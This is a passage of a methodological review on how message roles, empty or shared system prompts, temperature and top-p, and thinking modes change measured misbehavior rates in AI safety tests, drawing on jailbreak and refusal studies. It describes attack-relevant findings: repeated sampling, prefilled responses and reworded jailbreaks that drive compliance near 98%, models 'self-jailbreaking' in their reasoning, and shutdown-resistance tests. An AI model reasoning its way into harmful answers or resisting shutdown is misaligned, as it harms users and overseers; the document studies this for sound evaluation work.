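Message roles could determine which of two conflicting instructions takes priority, even if their wording stays the same. Suppose one instruction tells a model to complete a set of problems and another tells it to allow a shutdown. Under OpenAI's ranking, the shutdown instruction takes priority if it is in the developer message and the task is in the user's message. If the two are swapped, the task takes priority. If both are in the user's message, the model has only their wording and order to go by. A report of a shutdown-resistance rate therefore needs to state which message contained each instruction.

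In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured how the placement of ordinary rules affects whether models follow them. Five models each wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as required words and an exact closing sentence. Eliav put the same block of rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message with an empty system prompt. Each model received 960 requests, and software rather than a judge model checked every rule.

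In tests with 160 rules, moving the rules to the user's message affected models differently. The share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

The 1.8-point effect might not survive a stricter analysis, because each model wrote only 80 essays per placement at that length and the error ranges appear to treat the 160 rule checks in each essay as independent. No model followed all 160 rules in any essay, so the test was also far more demanding than a typical safety test with one or two instructions. Eliav's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, measured how well models followed harmless rules with no competing instructions.

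This is indirectly relevant to misbehavior because, if a safety rule is one of the instructions, a model that follows rules less reliably in one role will break that rule more often there. The official ranking of roles does not reliably predict which role that will be, since three of the five models did at least as well with the rules in the lower-ranked role.

### Is an empty system prompt neutral?

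Models tested with an empty system prompt do not necessarily receive the same text. GPT-5 receives hidden instructions, and open models such as gpt-oss and Qwen2.5 receive text from their templates. Leaving the prompt empty does keep the tester from adding wording that could favor one model, and it makes the test easy for others to repeat.

Even when the input really is empty, the models may follow different defaults. OpenAI's spec contains default instructions that apply until a developer or user changes them, and another AI company may have trained different defaults into its model. These differences are a problem only for some questions. A test of how each model behaves before anyone customizes it should measure the defaults too.

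A harder objection is that an empty system prompt may be normal for one model and unusual for another. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, reports that deployed models typically receive one that sets their identity, tools, output format and refusal behavior. Yet many API requests contain only a question. If one developer trained its model mostly on conversations with system prompts and another trained mostly without them, an empty system prompt would be less familiar to the first model. Unfamiliar formats can disrupt refusals, so an unfamiliar lack of a system prompt could plausibly do the same. Outsiders rarely know the training mix, so they cannot tell which model the empty prompt disadvantages, or by how much.

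A common prompt lets the tester state details that would otherwise vary, such as the date, the purpose of the conversation and the desired length. It also resembles deployment more closely than an empty field does. But results from Machado and colleagues show that the same text can have different effects, and GPT-5 mini's answer about the date shows that hidden text can override a common prompt. If the prompt includes an instruction to be harmless, the test partly measures how well each model follows that instruction rather than how it behaves without it.

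One argument for using each developer's recommended prompt is that every model is then tested in a condition its developer considers suitable. OpenAI advises that different models, and even different snapshots within a family, may need different prompts for the best results. But in misbehavior tests, some of a model's good behavior can come from the recommended wording. Vicuna's published prompt promises "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and does not mention harm, while another developer's might ask for caution. A developer could lower its model's measured misbehavior rate by adding one sentence to its recommended prompt, without changing the weights, and only customers who keep that prompt would benefit.

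An empty prompt is a reasonable reference condition, but it does not necessarily reveal a model's underlying behavior better than other prompts do. Testers can use one shared prompt to compare models in the same application, or each developer's recommended prompt to compare what developers supply. A general claim that one model misbehaves less than another should rest on a ranking that holds under both an empty prompt and at least one shared prompt. The ranking of Zephyr and Mistral-7B-Anthropic under Base64 attacks did not hold under both.

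## Temperature and other sampling settings

Two models given identical instructions can still differ in how software picks their words. At each step, a model assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these logits into probabilities and draws a token. Temperature, top-p and top-k affect only this selection and do not change the model's weights or input.

### How sampling changes the odds of a refusal

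Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature. The softmax function gives the token's probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely token is sampled more often, and a temperature above 1 has the opposite effect. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so software takes the token with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy decoding.

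Suppose the response to a harmful request depends on which of two tokens is sampled, one that begins a refusal or one that begins a compliant answer. If the refusal token leads by 3 logits, the probability of compliance at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{3/T})$. If the compliance token leads by 3, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-3/T})$.

| Temperature | Compliance when refusal leads by 3 | Compliance when compliance leads by 3 |
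|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 2.0 | 18.2% | 81.8% |

A higher temperature therefore makes a model comply more often with requests it usually refuses, and less often with requests it usually answers. Across a set of prompts, the two effects partly cancel. If refusal leads by 3 logits on 90 prompts and compliance leads by 3 on the other 10, the expected misbehavior rate is 10% near temperature 0 and 13.8% at temperature 1. With 50 prompts of each kind, it is 50% at every temperature. A real response involves sampling hundreds of tokens, and a model can start to comply and then refuse, so the example shows the direction of the effect at one decision but doesn't predict the rate for full responses.

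Top-k limits the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If $S$ is the set of tokens that survive, the software rescales their probabilities so that they sum to 1:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \;\text{ for } i \in S, \qquad p'_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

A cutoff can matter more than the temperature. In the first example at temperature 1, refusal has a probability of 95.3%. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only the refusal token, so the chance of compliance falls from 4.7% to zero. A top-p of 0.96 keeps both tokens and leaves the chance at 4.7%. A test report that gives only "temperature 1.0" could describe either case.

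### Defaults, recommendations and locks

Developers of open-weight models often publish recommended sampling values with the weights, and these values differ widely. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) ran 32 open models locally, each at its own suggested or default values, and gave three of the configurations as examples. Some hosted models don't let the tester set the temperature, especially when the model is thinking.

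| Model and route | Sampling values | Can the tester change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, open weights | Temperature 0.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, open weights | Temperature 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | Yes |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, open weights | Temperature 1.1, top-p 0.95 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 on AWS, thinking always on | Temperature 1.0 | No, the caller must send 1.0 or nothing |
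| Claude Opus 5 on Anthropic's API | Anthropic's default temperature | No, another temperature returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Default temperature | No, OpenRouter ignores the caller's temperature |
| Kimi models on Moonshot's API, in thinking mode | Moonshot's recommended values | No, the API enforces them |

Differences in recommended settings alone could make the three open models comply at different rates. Suppose all three had the same logits, with refusal ahead by 3, and the software applied temperature before top-p, as is usual. Seed-OSS would comply 6.1% of the time. Neither Qwen model would ever comply, because the probability of refusal alone would exceed its top-p threshold. In this two-token setting, compliance is never sampled once refusal leads by about 1.0 logit under the Instruct model's settings, 1.8 under the Thinking model's and 3.2 under those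 of Seed-OSS.

Li and colleagues ranked Qwen3-Next among the three safest model families and Seed-OSS among the three most vulnerable. The sampling values alone would favor that order, but the researchers did not vary sampling, so their results cannot show how much it contributed to the ranking. One comparison suggests that it contributed little. When the attack wrote the first words of Seed-OSS's response for it, the success rate was 96.5%. Without those words, the rate was 0.6%, even at a temperature of 1.1.

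Li and colleagues chose the suggested values because these normally give better performance and most requests use them. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn how each model behaves in ordinary use. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of the weights might prefer to run every model at the same temperature, but this does not guarantee equal randomness, because training determines how far apart a model's logits are. If one model's logits are all twice as far apart as another's, the first model at temperature 2 has the same probabilities as the second at temperature 1. This is one plausible reason developers recommend different temperatures.

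Locked temperatures limit the choice further. To match Claude Fable 5, a tester would have to run Qwen3-Next-Thinking at 1.0 instead of 0.6. Qwen's developer does not suggest 1.0, and fewer customers probably use it. The tester would also have to decide whether to change top-p from 0.95. Keeping it there would make rare responses from Qwen less likely, and matching the temperatures would not show whether Fable 5 has a similar cutoff.

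### How often the same prompt gets a different answer

*The Instability of Safety* isolates the effect of temperature better than the other experiments, because it switched off top-p and top-k and used no system prompt. It sent each of 876 harmful requests to four open models five times at each temperature (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), with a different random seed each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A request counted as a flip if a model's five responses to it at one temperature did not all get the same label.

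| Share of prompts that flipped | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 4.9% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 9.9% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 11.3% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 12.6% |

Temperature affected some models more than others. At temperature 0, Qwen3 flipped on more than twice as many prompts as Llama, but at 1.0 it flipped on fewer than Llama did. A tester ranking the two models by consistency would therefore get opposite results at these two temperatures.

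The flips at temperature 0 need a separate explanation, since greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Part of the cause is that graphics processors can round intermediate results differently from run to run, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first. At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen2.5. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, had the same problem with a top-k of 1, which should also be deterministic. Their Llama 2 model sometimes gave two slightly different answers to one prompt.

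Some flips also come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. All five responses were identical for 154 Qwen2.5 prompts, and the judge gave them mixed labels for 9 of those prompts. For Llama, this happened on 1 of 643 such prompts. So even the comparison between models at temperature 0 includes some randomness from the judge's sampling, and more for Qwen2.5 than for Llama.

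How much a model's responses vary also depends on the prompt. The study called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 responses to it had the same label. It found that 89.3% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. The categories are rough because the study sorted prompts by keyword, but a benchmark with many copyright requests would probably be much more sensitive to temperature than one about self-harm.

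A tester can compensate for a high temperature with more samples. For Llama, one response matched the majority label of all five responses for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three responses raised the match rate at 1.0 to 94.8%. Models that only run at 1.0 therefore need more samples to reach the same precision as models that can run at 0.

### How far the overall rate moves

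A higher temperature can flip many prompts without changing the overall misbehavior rate, if it turns as many refusals into compliance as it turns compliance into refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. The two-token example would predict a rise, since the models refused most of these prompts. The paper suggests that text sampled at a high temperature may be less coherent and so engage less with the request. Some responses may also have moved from full compliance to partial help.

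Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 on models fine-tuned on harmless instruction data. For each of two datasets, they fine-tuned five copies of Llama-3.2-1B and five of Mistral-7B, then tested them on 440 unsafe requests. The Llama models' average harmfulness score was always somewhat higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models' scores.

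The increase for Llama is less certain than "always" suggests. The ranges across the five copies overlapped heavily, so a researcher who had trained only one copy could have found the opposite. In the most extreme case, Llama copies that differed only in their training seed scored from 73% to 82%. These models complied with most requests, so the two-token example would suggest a lower score at the higher temperature. The score could still rise if refusals led by narrower margins than compliance did, and fine-tuning that weakens refusals could cause that.

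Fraser and colleagues also changed a second setting, using a min-p of 0.1 at temperature 0.7, which removes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable token. If the software applies temperature first, this rules out any token more than about 1.6 logits below the top one. The cutoff would remove the rare compliant openings that a higher temperature makes more likely, so the experiment may understate the effect of temperature 0.7 alone.

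The largest of these studies also gives the most reassuring evidence. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 16 hosted models from five developers on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten responses to each. They used up to four sampling configurations per model:

| Name in the study | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Low-Creativity | 0.4 | 1.0 |
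| Standard | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| High-Risk | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Chaos | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Within a single model, the unsafe rate varied across sampling configurations by between 0.26 percentage points (Claude 3 Haiku) and 2.51 points (a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash). Changing the judge had a larger effect than changing the sampling configuration on the three models where Zhang and colleagues tried it. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as judge, the rate for GPT-4o mini rose by 3.14 points, compared with a spread of 0.62 points across sampling configurations. For a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures were 3.83 and 1.46 points.

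Agreement on individual responses was weaker than the stable totals might suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found values from 0.48 to 0.76 across the models. Some of the disagreement would have appeared even between two runs at the same settings, because each response is sampled randomly. But the configurations also had some effect, since median agreement was 0.66 between Low-Creativity and Standard but 0.55 between Chaos and Standard.

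Zhang and colleagues state that configurations with higher temperatures "consistently" had higher unsafe rates, but their results include exceptions. Claude 3 Haiku had its lowest unsafe rate at temperature 1.0, the highest it ran at, and GPT-4.1 mini was safer at 0.7 than at 0.4. Because top-p changed along with temperature, the study cannot show which of the two caused any of these differences. For example, the Standard configuration had a higher temperature than Low-Creativity but also cut off the least likely tokens.

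The models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all ran at temperature 1.3, but the two Claude models did not. The Claude family's unsafe rates, from 2.3% to 4.4%, therefore leave out the configuration that produced the highest rates in the GPT, Gemini and Grok families. The omission probably made little difference, because rates varied little within each model. Sampling also cannot explain the largest gaps in the study, such as 28.1% for one Grok configuration against 3.0% for DeepSeek's worst. It could, however, affect the ranking of models whose rates differ by only a percentage point or two.

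The studies suggest that ordinary changes in temperature move the average misbehavior rate by a few points at most and do not consistently raise or lower it. There is little evidence for current models, since *The Instability of Safety* and Fraser and colleagues' main experiments used open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. All three studies also measured refusals of harmful requests rather than deception or cheating in long agent tasks. An agent samples thousands of tokens in one run, and an early one can determine which files it opens or which tool it calls, so results from single answers may not apply to agents.

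### One response or any of many

The effect of temperature can be far larger when a test counts a prompt as a failure if any one of several responses is harmful. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a single response to prompt $i$ is harmful. With $n$ prompts and $k$ independent responses to each, the two expected rates are

$$R_{\text{one}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i, \qquad R_{\text{any of } k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right]$$

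The single-sample rate depends only on the average of the $q_i$, but the any-of-$k$ rate also depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts. Suppose model A always fails on 5 of 100 prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 5% of the time on each prompt. Both have a single-sample rate of 5%. With ten responses per prompt, A still fails on 5% of prompts, because its outcome on each prompt is always the same. B is expected to fail at least once on about 40% of prompts ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

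For a given average failure rate, the any-of-$k$ rate (the share of prompts with at least one failure in $k$ samples) is lowest when the model always fails on some prompts and never on the rest, and highest when it fails equally often on all of them. A published single-sample rate of 5% is therefore compatible with an any-of-ten rate between 5% and 40%. Converting one rate into the other requires the number of failures on each prompt, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies do not even state clearly how they computed their rates.

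Temperature moves a model between these extremes. Under fully deterministic greedy decoding, each prompt either always fails or never fails, as with model A. At higher temperatures, prompts that never failed begin to fail occasionally, and some that always failed sometimes get a refusal. The average failure rate can stay nearly the same while the failures spread across more prompts.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 13B Chat. They took 100 harmful prompts and 49 sampling configurations from an earlier study, added runs at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each configuration. The single-sample rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. For many prompts, the chance of a harmful response fell at higher temperatures. But for more prompts it rose from practically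 zero to a small chance, and many of those prompts then produced at least one harmful response in 49 tries. In the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the single-sample rate rose more clearly with temperature.

The earlier study compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. It reported a success rate of 89% for the first, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for the second, which adds an optimized string of tokens to the request. However, the first attack had 392 tries per prompt and the second had one. If each try had a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, 392 tries would produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time. The 58-point gap is therefore little evidence that the first attack is better.

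Differences in temperature can make comparisons between developers' models misleading. A tester might run model A at temperature 0 and model B at a locked temperature of 1.0, and report that 5% of prompts to A and 40% of prompts to B produced a harmful answer at least once in ten tries. B would look eight times as dangerous even if a typical user, who asks once, were equally likely to get a harmful answer from either. Reporting only the single-sample rates would hide that B is much more likely to give a harmful answer to someone who keeps trying.

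Repeated attempts are a realistic threat. In *The Instability of Safety*, 454 combinations of a model and a prompt produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. For the median combination, an attacker would need to ask about twice to get it. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and the model gave at least one response judged harmful to 83% of the requests. Most of the elaborate attacks in the study that supplied those requests had scored below 60% on Llama 2, although that study used a different judge.

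That 83% overstates the danger because some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, a model that never misbehaves would still have an any-of-ten rate of 9.6% and an any-of-49 rate of 39%. High temperatures can add to these errors by producing garbled text. In the earlier study, the judge marked responses containing only control tokens as harmful until the researchers filtered them out.

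Fraser and colleagues recommend testing safety at all the generation settings that users can reach, including extreme combinations. A locked temperature makes it harder to test two models at the same temperature, but it also prevents an attacker from raising the temperature to 2.0 and trying again, which matters for any-of-$k$ rates. A comparison of how well two hosted models withstand persistent attackers should therefore allow the same number of tries against each model and use the worst settings that each model's interface allows, even if those settings differ.

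## Switching thinking on and off

Sampling settings act on probabilities that the model has already computed. Thinking changes the probabilities themselves, because the model writes its reasoning first and every token of the answer then depends on it. With a hybrid model, a tester can turn this step on or off while the weights stay the same. If the prompts and the judge also stay the same, the effect of thinking on the misbehavior rate of a model with weights $\theta$ is

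$$\Delta(\theta) = R(\theta, \text{on}) - R(\theta, \text{off})$$

A positive value means that the model misbehaves more often when it thinks.

Without such a switch, testers have to compare separate models. OLMo 3, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, has an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that reasons first, both built on the same base model. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 hazardous prompts. The judge marked 15.3% of the Think version's answers unsafe, compared with 9.8% of the Instruct version's. But the two versions were also trained on different data and with different objectives, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

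A switch removes that difficulty, but other things can change with the mode. Responses get longer when thinking is on, so a limit on output length cuts off more of them. The recommended sampling values may also differ, as they do for the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next.

### Which models have a switch

Leading models differ in whether they allow this test at all, and the newest ones often don't.

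| Model | Can the tester turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 | No, thinking is always on |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No, the API rejects the effort level "none" |
| gpt-oss | No, the lowest effort level is "low" |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes, with the effort level "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, at any effort level |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, but only at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Partly, since the option removes only the thinking at the start of a response |
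| Kimi K2.5 and the original Qwen3 models | Yes, through an option in the chat template |
| Qwen3-Instruct-2507 | Not applicable, since it has no thinking mode |

Some models also decide whether to think. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking, and Latif and colleagues used it when they tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. For these models, as for the original Qwen3 models, "thinking on" means only that the model may think. A tester can't measure the effect of thinking by comparing responses with and without reasoning, because the model may think mainly about requests that are hard to judge.

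Outsiders therefore cannot measure $\Delta$ for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Qwen3 is much easier to study because it has a thinking switch, open weights and a visible reasoning trace at many model sizes.

### Three studies of Qwen3

Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3 on the AILuminate prompts and on 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. They took one response per prompt with greedy decoding, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three sizes on 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, which includes prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta.

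| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers in Latif and colleagues, off | On | Harmful answers in Mao and colleagues, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | – | – |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | – | – |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14B | – | – | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32B | – | – | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The rate rose with thinking in all seven comparisons, but the evidence is weaker for some than for others. In Latif and colleagues' study, the 8B model gave a net 28 more unsafe answers with thinking on, across the 1,626 prompts it answered in both modes. A prompt-by-prompt test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That test also doesn't account for differences between repeated runs, which can be several points even with greedy decoding. The larger increases at 0.6B and 1.7B are much harder to attribute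 to chance. The 4B and 8B models also ran at 4-bit precision, and the full-precision versions might respond differently to the switch.

The increases Mao and colleagues found are clearer. If the runs in the two modes were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 1.5 percentage points. The increase would then be a little more than two standard errors for the 14B model and about seven for the 32B model.

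Their results also show how comparing models in different thinking modes can mislead. The 14B model gave fewer harmful answers than the 8B model in both modes, but a tester who ran the 8B model with thinking off and the 14B model with thinking on would have found almost no difference (35.4% against 35.6%). Even when both models run in the same mode, the comparison between 14B and 32B depends on which mode is used. The 32B model's rate of harmful answers was 1.4 percentage points lower than the 14B model's with thinking off, which could be chance, and 5.9 points higher with thinking on.

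*SafeRBench* partly contradicts both studies. It used 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across six kinds of harm and three levels of severity. Thinking made the 0.6B model's answers riskier, as in Latif and colleagues' study. In mid-sized models, however, thinking made answers less risky and harder to act on, and refusals became more common. The effect reversed again in the 235B model, which neither of the other studies tested.

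### Why the studies disagree

Differences in scoring could produce this disagreement even if the models had behaved identically. Latif et al. and Mao et al. classified each answer as harmful or not. In *SafeRBench*, a judge model gave each answer two grades from 0 to 3, one for risk and one for how feasible it would be to carry out. Software counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

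Suppose that with thinking off, a model answers 10 out of 100 requests, each with a risk grade of 3, and refuses the rest. With thinking on, it gives 20 vaguer answers with a grade of 1. Counting refusals as 0, the average grade falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so thinking looks safer. But if a yes-or-no judge counts the vaguer answers as unsafe too, the unsafe rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Thinking could plausibly have this effect on real models, for example by making them add warnings and leave out details while still helping.

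The prompts probably also matter. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B had an average risk score of only 4.3 out of 100 in *SafeRBench*, but gave harmful answers to 41.5% of Mao and colleagues' WildJailbreak queries. The scales differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the WildJailbreak queries were much harder to refuse. Reasoning may help a model recognize a plainly harmful request, yet still lead it to give a harmful answer when the prompt supplies an excuse.

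This can't fully explain the disagreement with Latif and colleagues, whose main prompts were not elaborate jailbreaks either. But their increase for the 8B model is small, so there may be little to explain there. Sampling could also contribute, since *SafeRBench* ran open models at their recommended settings while Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding in both modes. Separating these explanations would require scoring the same Qwen3 outputs with both kinds of rubric.

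Jailbreaks that get a model to comply with nearly every request can hide the effect of thinking. Latif and colleagues reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles and scored the responses with the benchmark's own judge. On the original requests, Qwen3-8B complied 37.1% of the time with thinking off and 58.6% with thinking on. Under the most effective rewording for each mode, the rates were 92.6% and 98.0%, so a test that used only those rewordings would have found a small effect.

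### Counting the reasoning trace

The increases reported above count only the final answer. A model can also write harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse, so Latif and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the reasoning trace separately and counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the final answer was unsafe. They also used Llama Guard 2 as a judge on the AILuminate prompts and SORRY-Bench's own judge on the SORRY-Bench prompts.

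| Increase with thinking on, in percentage points | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, answer only | 5.7 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, trace or answer | 10.0 | 13.4 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Llama Guard 2, AILuminate only | 13.2 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| SORRY-Bench judge, SORRY-Bench only | 14.0 | 22.2 | 21.9 | 21.5 |

Counting the reasoning trace triples the measured effect for the 8B model and makes the effect statistically clear at all four model sizes. The SORRY-Bench judge's increase for the 8B model is more than twelve times the answer-only figure from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the two figures cover different sets of prompts. The trace may also explain part of the difference. In the rewording tests, the SORRY-Bench judge read the raw response for most styles, and if it did the same for the original requests, it read the reasoning too.

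Counting the trace can only increase the effect of thinking, because it gives the judge a second text in which to find something harmful when thinking is on and leaves the rate unchanged when thinking is off, since there is no trace. The figures imply that about 4% to 5% of prompts produced a harmful trace without an answer that the judge marked unsafe. For the 8B model, roughly two in five unsafe answers followed a trace that the judge had marked safe. Some of those traces may have contained harmful text that the judge never saw, since the software gave the judge only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a long text.

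The appropriate count depends on who can read the trace. Someone who runs Qwen3 at home sees everything the model writes, so harmful instructions in the reasoning reach them even if the answer is a refusal. If a company hides the trace from its users, the answer-only rate is a better measure of the harmful content they could receive. A harmful hidden trace still matters, because a small change in the prompt might move its content into the answer.

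Providers of most hosted models hide the trace, so testers can score only the answers, as Latif and colleagues did for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Some providers offer a summary of the trace, but it isn't an adequate substitute because it can leave out the harmful details or describe them in harmless terms. Testers who include a model with a hidden trace in a comparison must therefore score only the answers for every model, though they can report trace results for open models separately.

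### What models do with thinking off

A hybrid model can still reason with thinking turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has no thinking mode. On the competition problems in AIME24, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens on average and the older model wrote 1,729. Qwen3-8B also used words such as "wait" and "hmm", which typically accompany reconsideration, 184 times, while the older model never used them. In one example, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning section empty, worked through a geometry problem in the answer, wrote that something was incorrect and then gave a wrong result.

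Wang and colleagues also used a judge model to check the off-mode outputs of three Qwen3 sizes, and found reasoning outside the proper section in 92% to 100% of them. This is less alarming than it seems because the geometry prompt included the instruction to "reason step by step", and almost any model that follows that instruction will write some reasoning in its answer.

A training experiment gives better evidence that training a model to think affects its answers with thinking off. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model only on direct answers and another on both direct answers and answers with thinking. On the mathematics test MATH500, the first copy wrote 430 tokens per problem and never used the reflective words. The second wrote 2,971 tokens per problem with thinking off and used those words 64,622 times across the evaluation. The effect was much weaker on AIME24, where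 the second copy wrote 854 tokens to the first copy's 583 and used only one reflective word.

The amount of leakage also depends on how the developer trains the model. More training data, a larger share of direct answers and a first stage devoted only to reasoning all reduced it. Combining these changes shortened off-mode answers on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens. Two developers' models can therefore do quite different amounts of reasoning with thinking switched "off".

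In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues describe Qwen3's off mode as "a softened form of thinking" and argue that better training data alone cannot fully separate the modes. They attribute the remaining leakage between modes to shared parameters, and tested this by giving each mode its own copy of part of the network. On AIME24, off-mode answers from a Qwen3-4B model modified this way were 4,101 tokens long, compared with 8,665 for a model trained on the same data without the separate copies. Reflective words fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer.

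Using a dedicated non-thinking model doesn't guarantee direct answers either. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, wrote 9,932 tokens per AIME24 problem and used 2.06 reflective words per answer. With thinking off, the hybrid Qwen3-4B wrote somewhat more than that but used only 0.17 reflective words per answer. Both would appear in a results table as "no thinking".

If responses to harmful requests contain reasoning even with thinking off, comparing the two modes would probably understate the effect of reasoning. This leakage could also bias answer-only scores in the opposite direction. With thinking on, a model might reason about a harmful plan in its trace and then refuse, and the judge would see only the refusal. With thinking off, the same reasoning would appear in the answer and could be scored as unsafe.

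Neither study of leakage used harmful requests. Testers who do use them can easily check for reasoning in answers given with thinking off by recording the length of the answers and reading a sample.

### How reasoning can help or harm

There is good reason to expect thinking to make models safer, because a model with room to reason can recall its rules and consider what the user wants before answering. Latif and colleagues cite deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over written safety rules, as a method that improved safety. *SafeRBench* also found that models that recognized harmful intent in their traces gave less risky answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 across its 19 models. However, this compares different models, and better general training could improve both recognition and answers.

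Reasoning can also lead a model to help with a request that it has already identified as harmful, which Mao and colleagues call a self-jailbreak. For instance, a model asked how to build a bomb may note the danger, then decide that the user could be a student and answer. Nearly 80% of the unsafe responses that the researchers analyzed followed this pattern, and for DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. In the other unsafe responses, the model did not identify the harm at all.

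Mao and colleagues classified these cases for five models. For each model, more than half of the cases involved a warning, on the assumption that adding a disclaimer would make the answer safe. In most of the others, the model reinterpreted the request as harmless. Only 2% to 5% involved confused logic.

These shares don't show that reasoning caused the unsafe answers. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41.5% of the queries. If about 80% of those answers were self-jailbreaks, they account for roughly 33 percentage points, but turning thinking on raised the rate by only 10.6 points. Either the model would have answered many of the same requests without thinking, or thinking prevented nearly as many harmful answers elsewhere as it caused. In both cases, the trace may describe how the model justified an answer it was already inclined to give.

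*SafeRBench* attributes the higher risk in the largest Qwen3 model to a similar "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats malicious goals as reasonable assumptions. That model recognized harmful intent less consistently, scoring 71.1 out of 100, compared with 92.9 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The gap fits this explanation, but the two models differ in more than size, and the result doesn't isolate the tendency to help.

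Further training can make a model's reasoning much safer. Mao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rewrite the later steps of its unsafe reasoning, then trained the model on the corrected traces and the safe answers that followed. On 250 WildJailbreak prompts, the share of successful attacks fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at 97.6%. The training could also have improved the off mode, so these results don't measure $\Delta$, but they do show that a model can keep its reasoning ability without using it to justify harmful answers.

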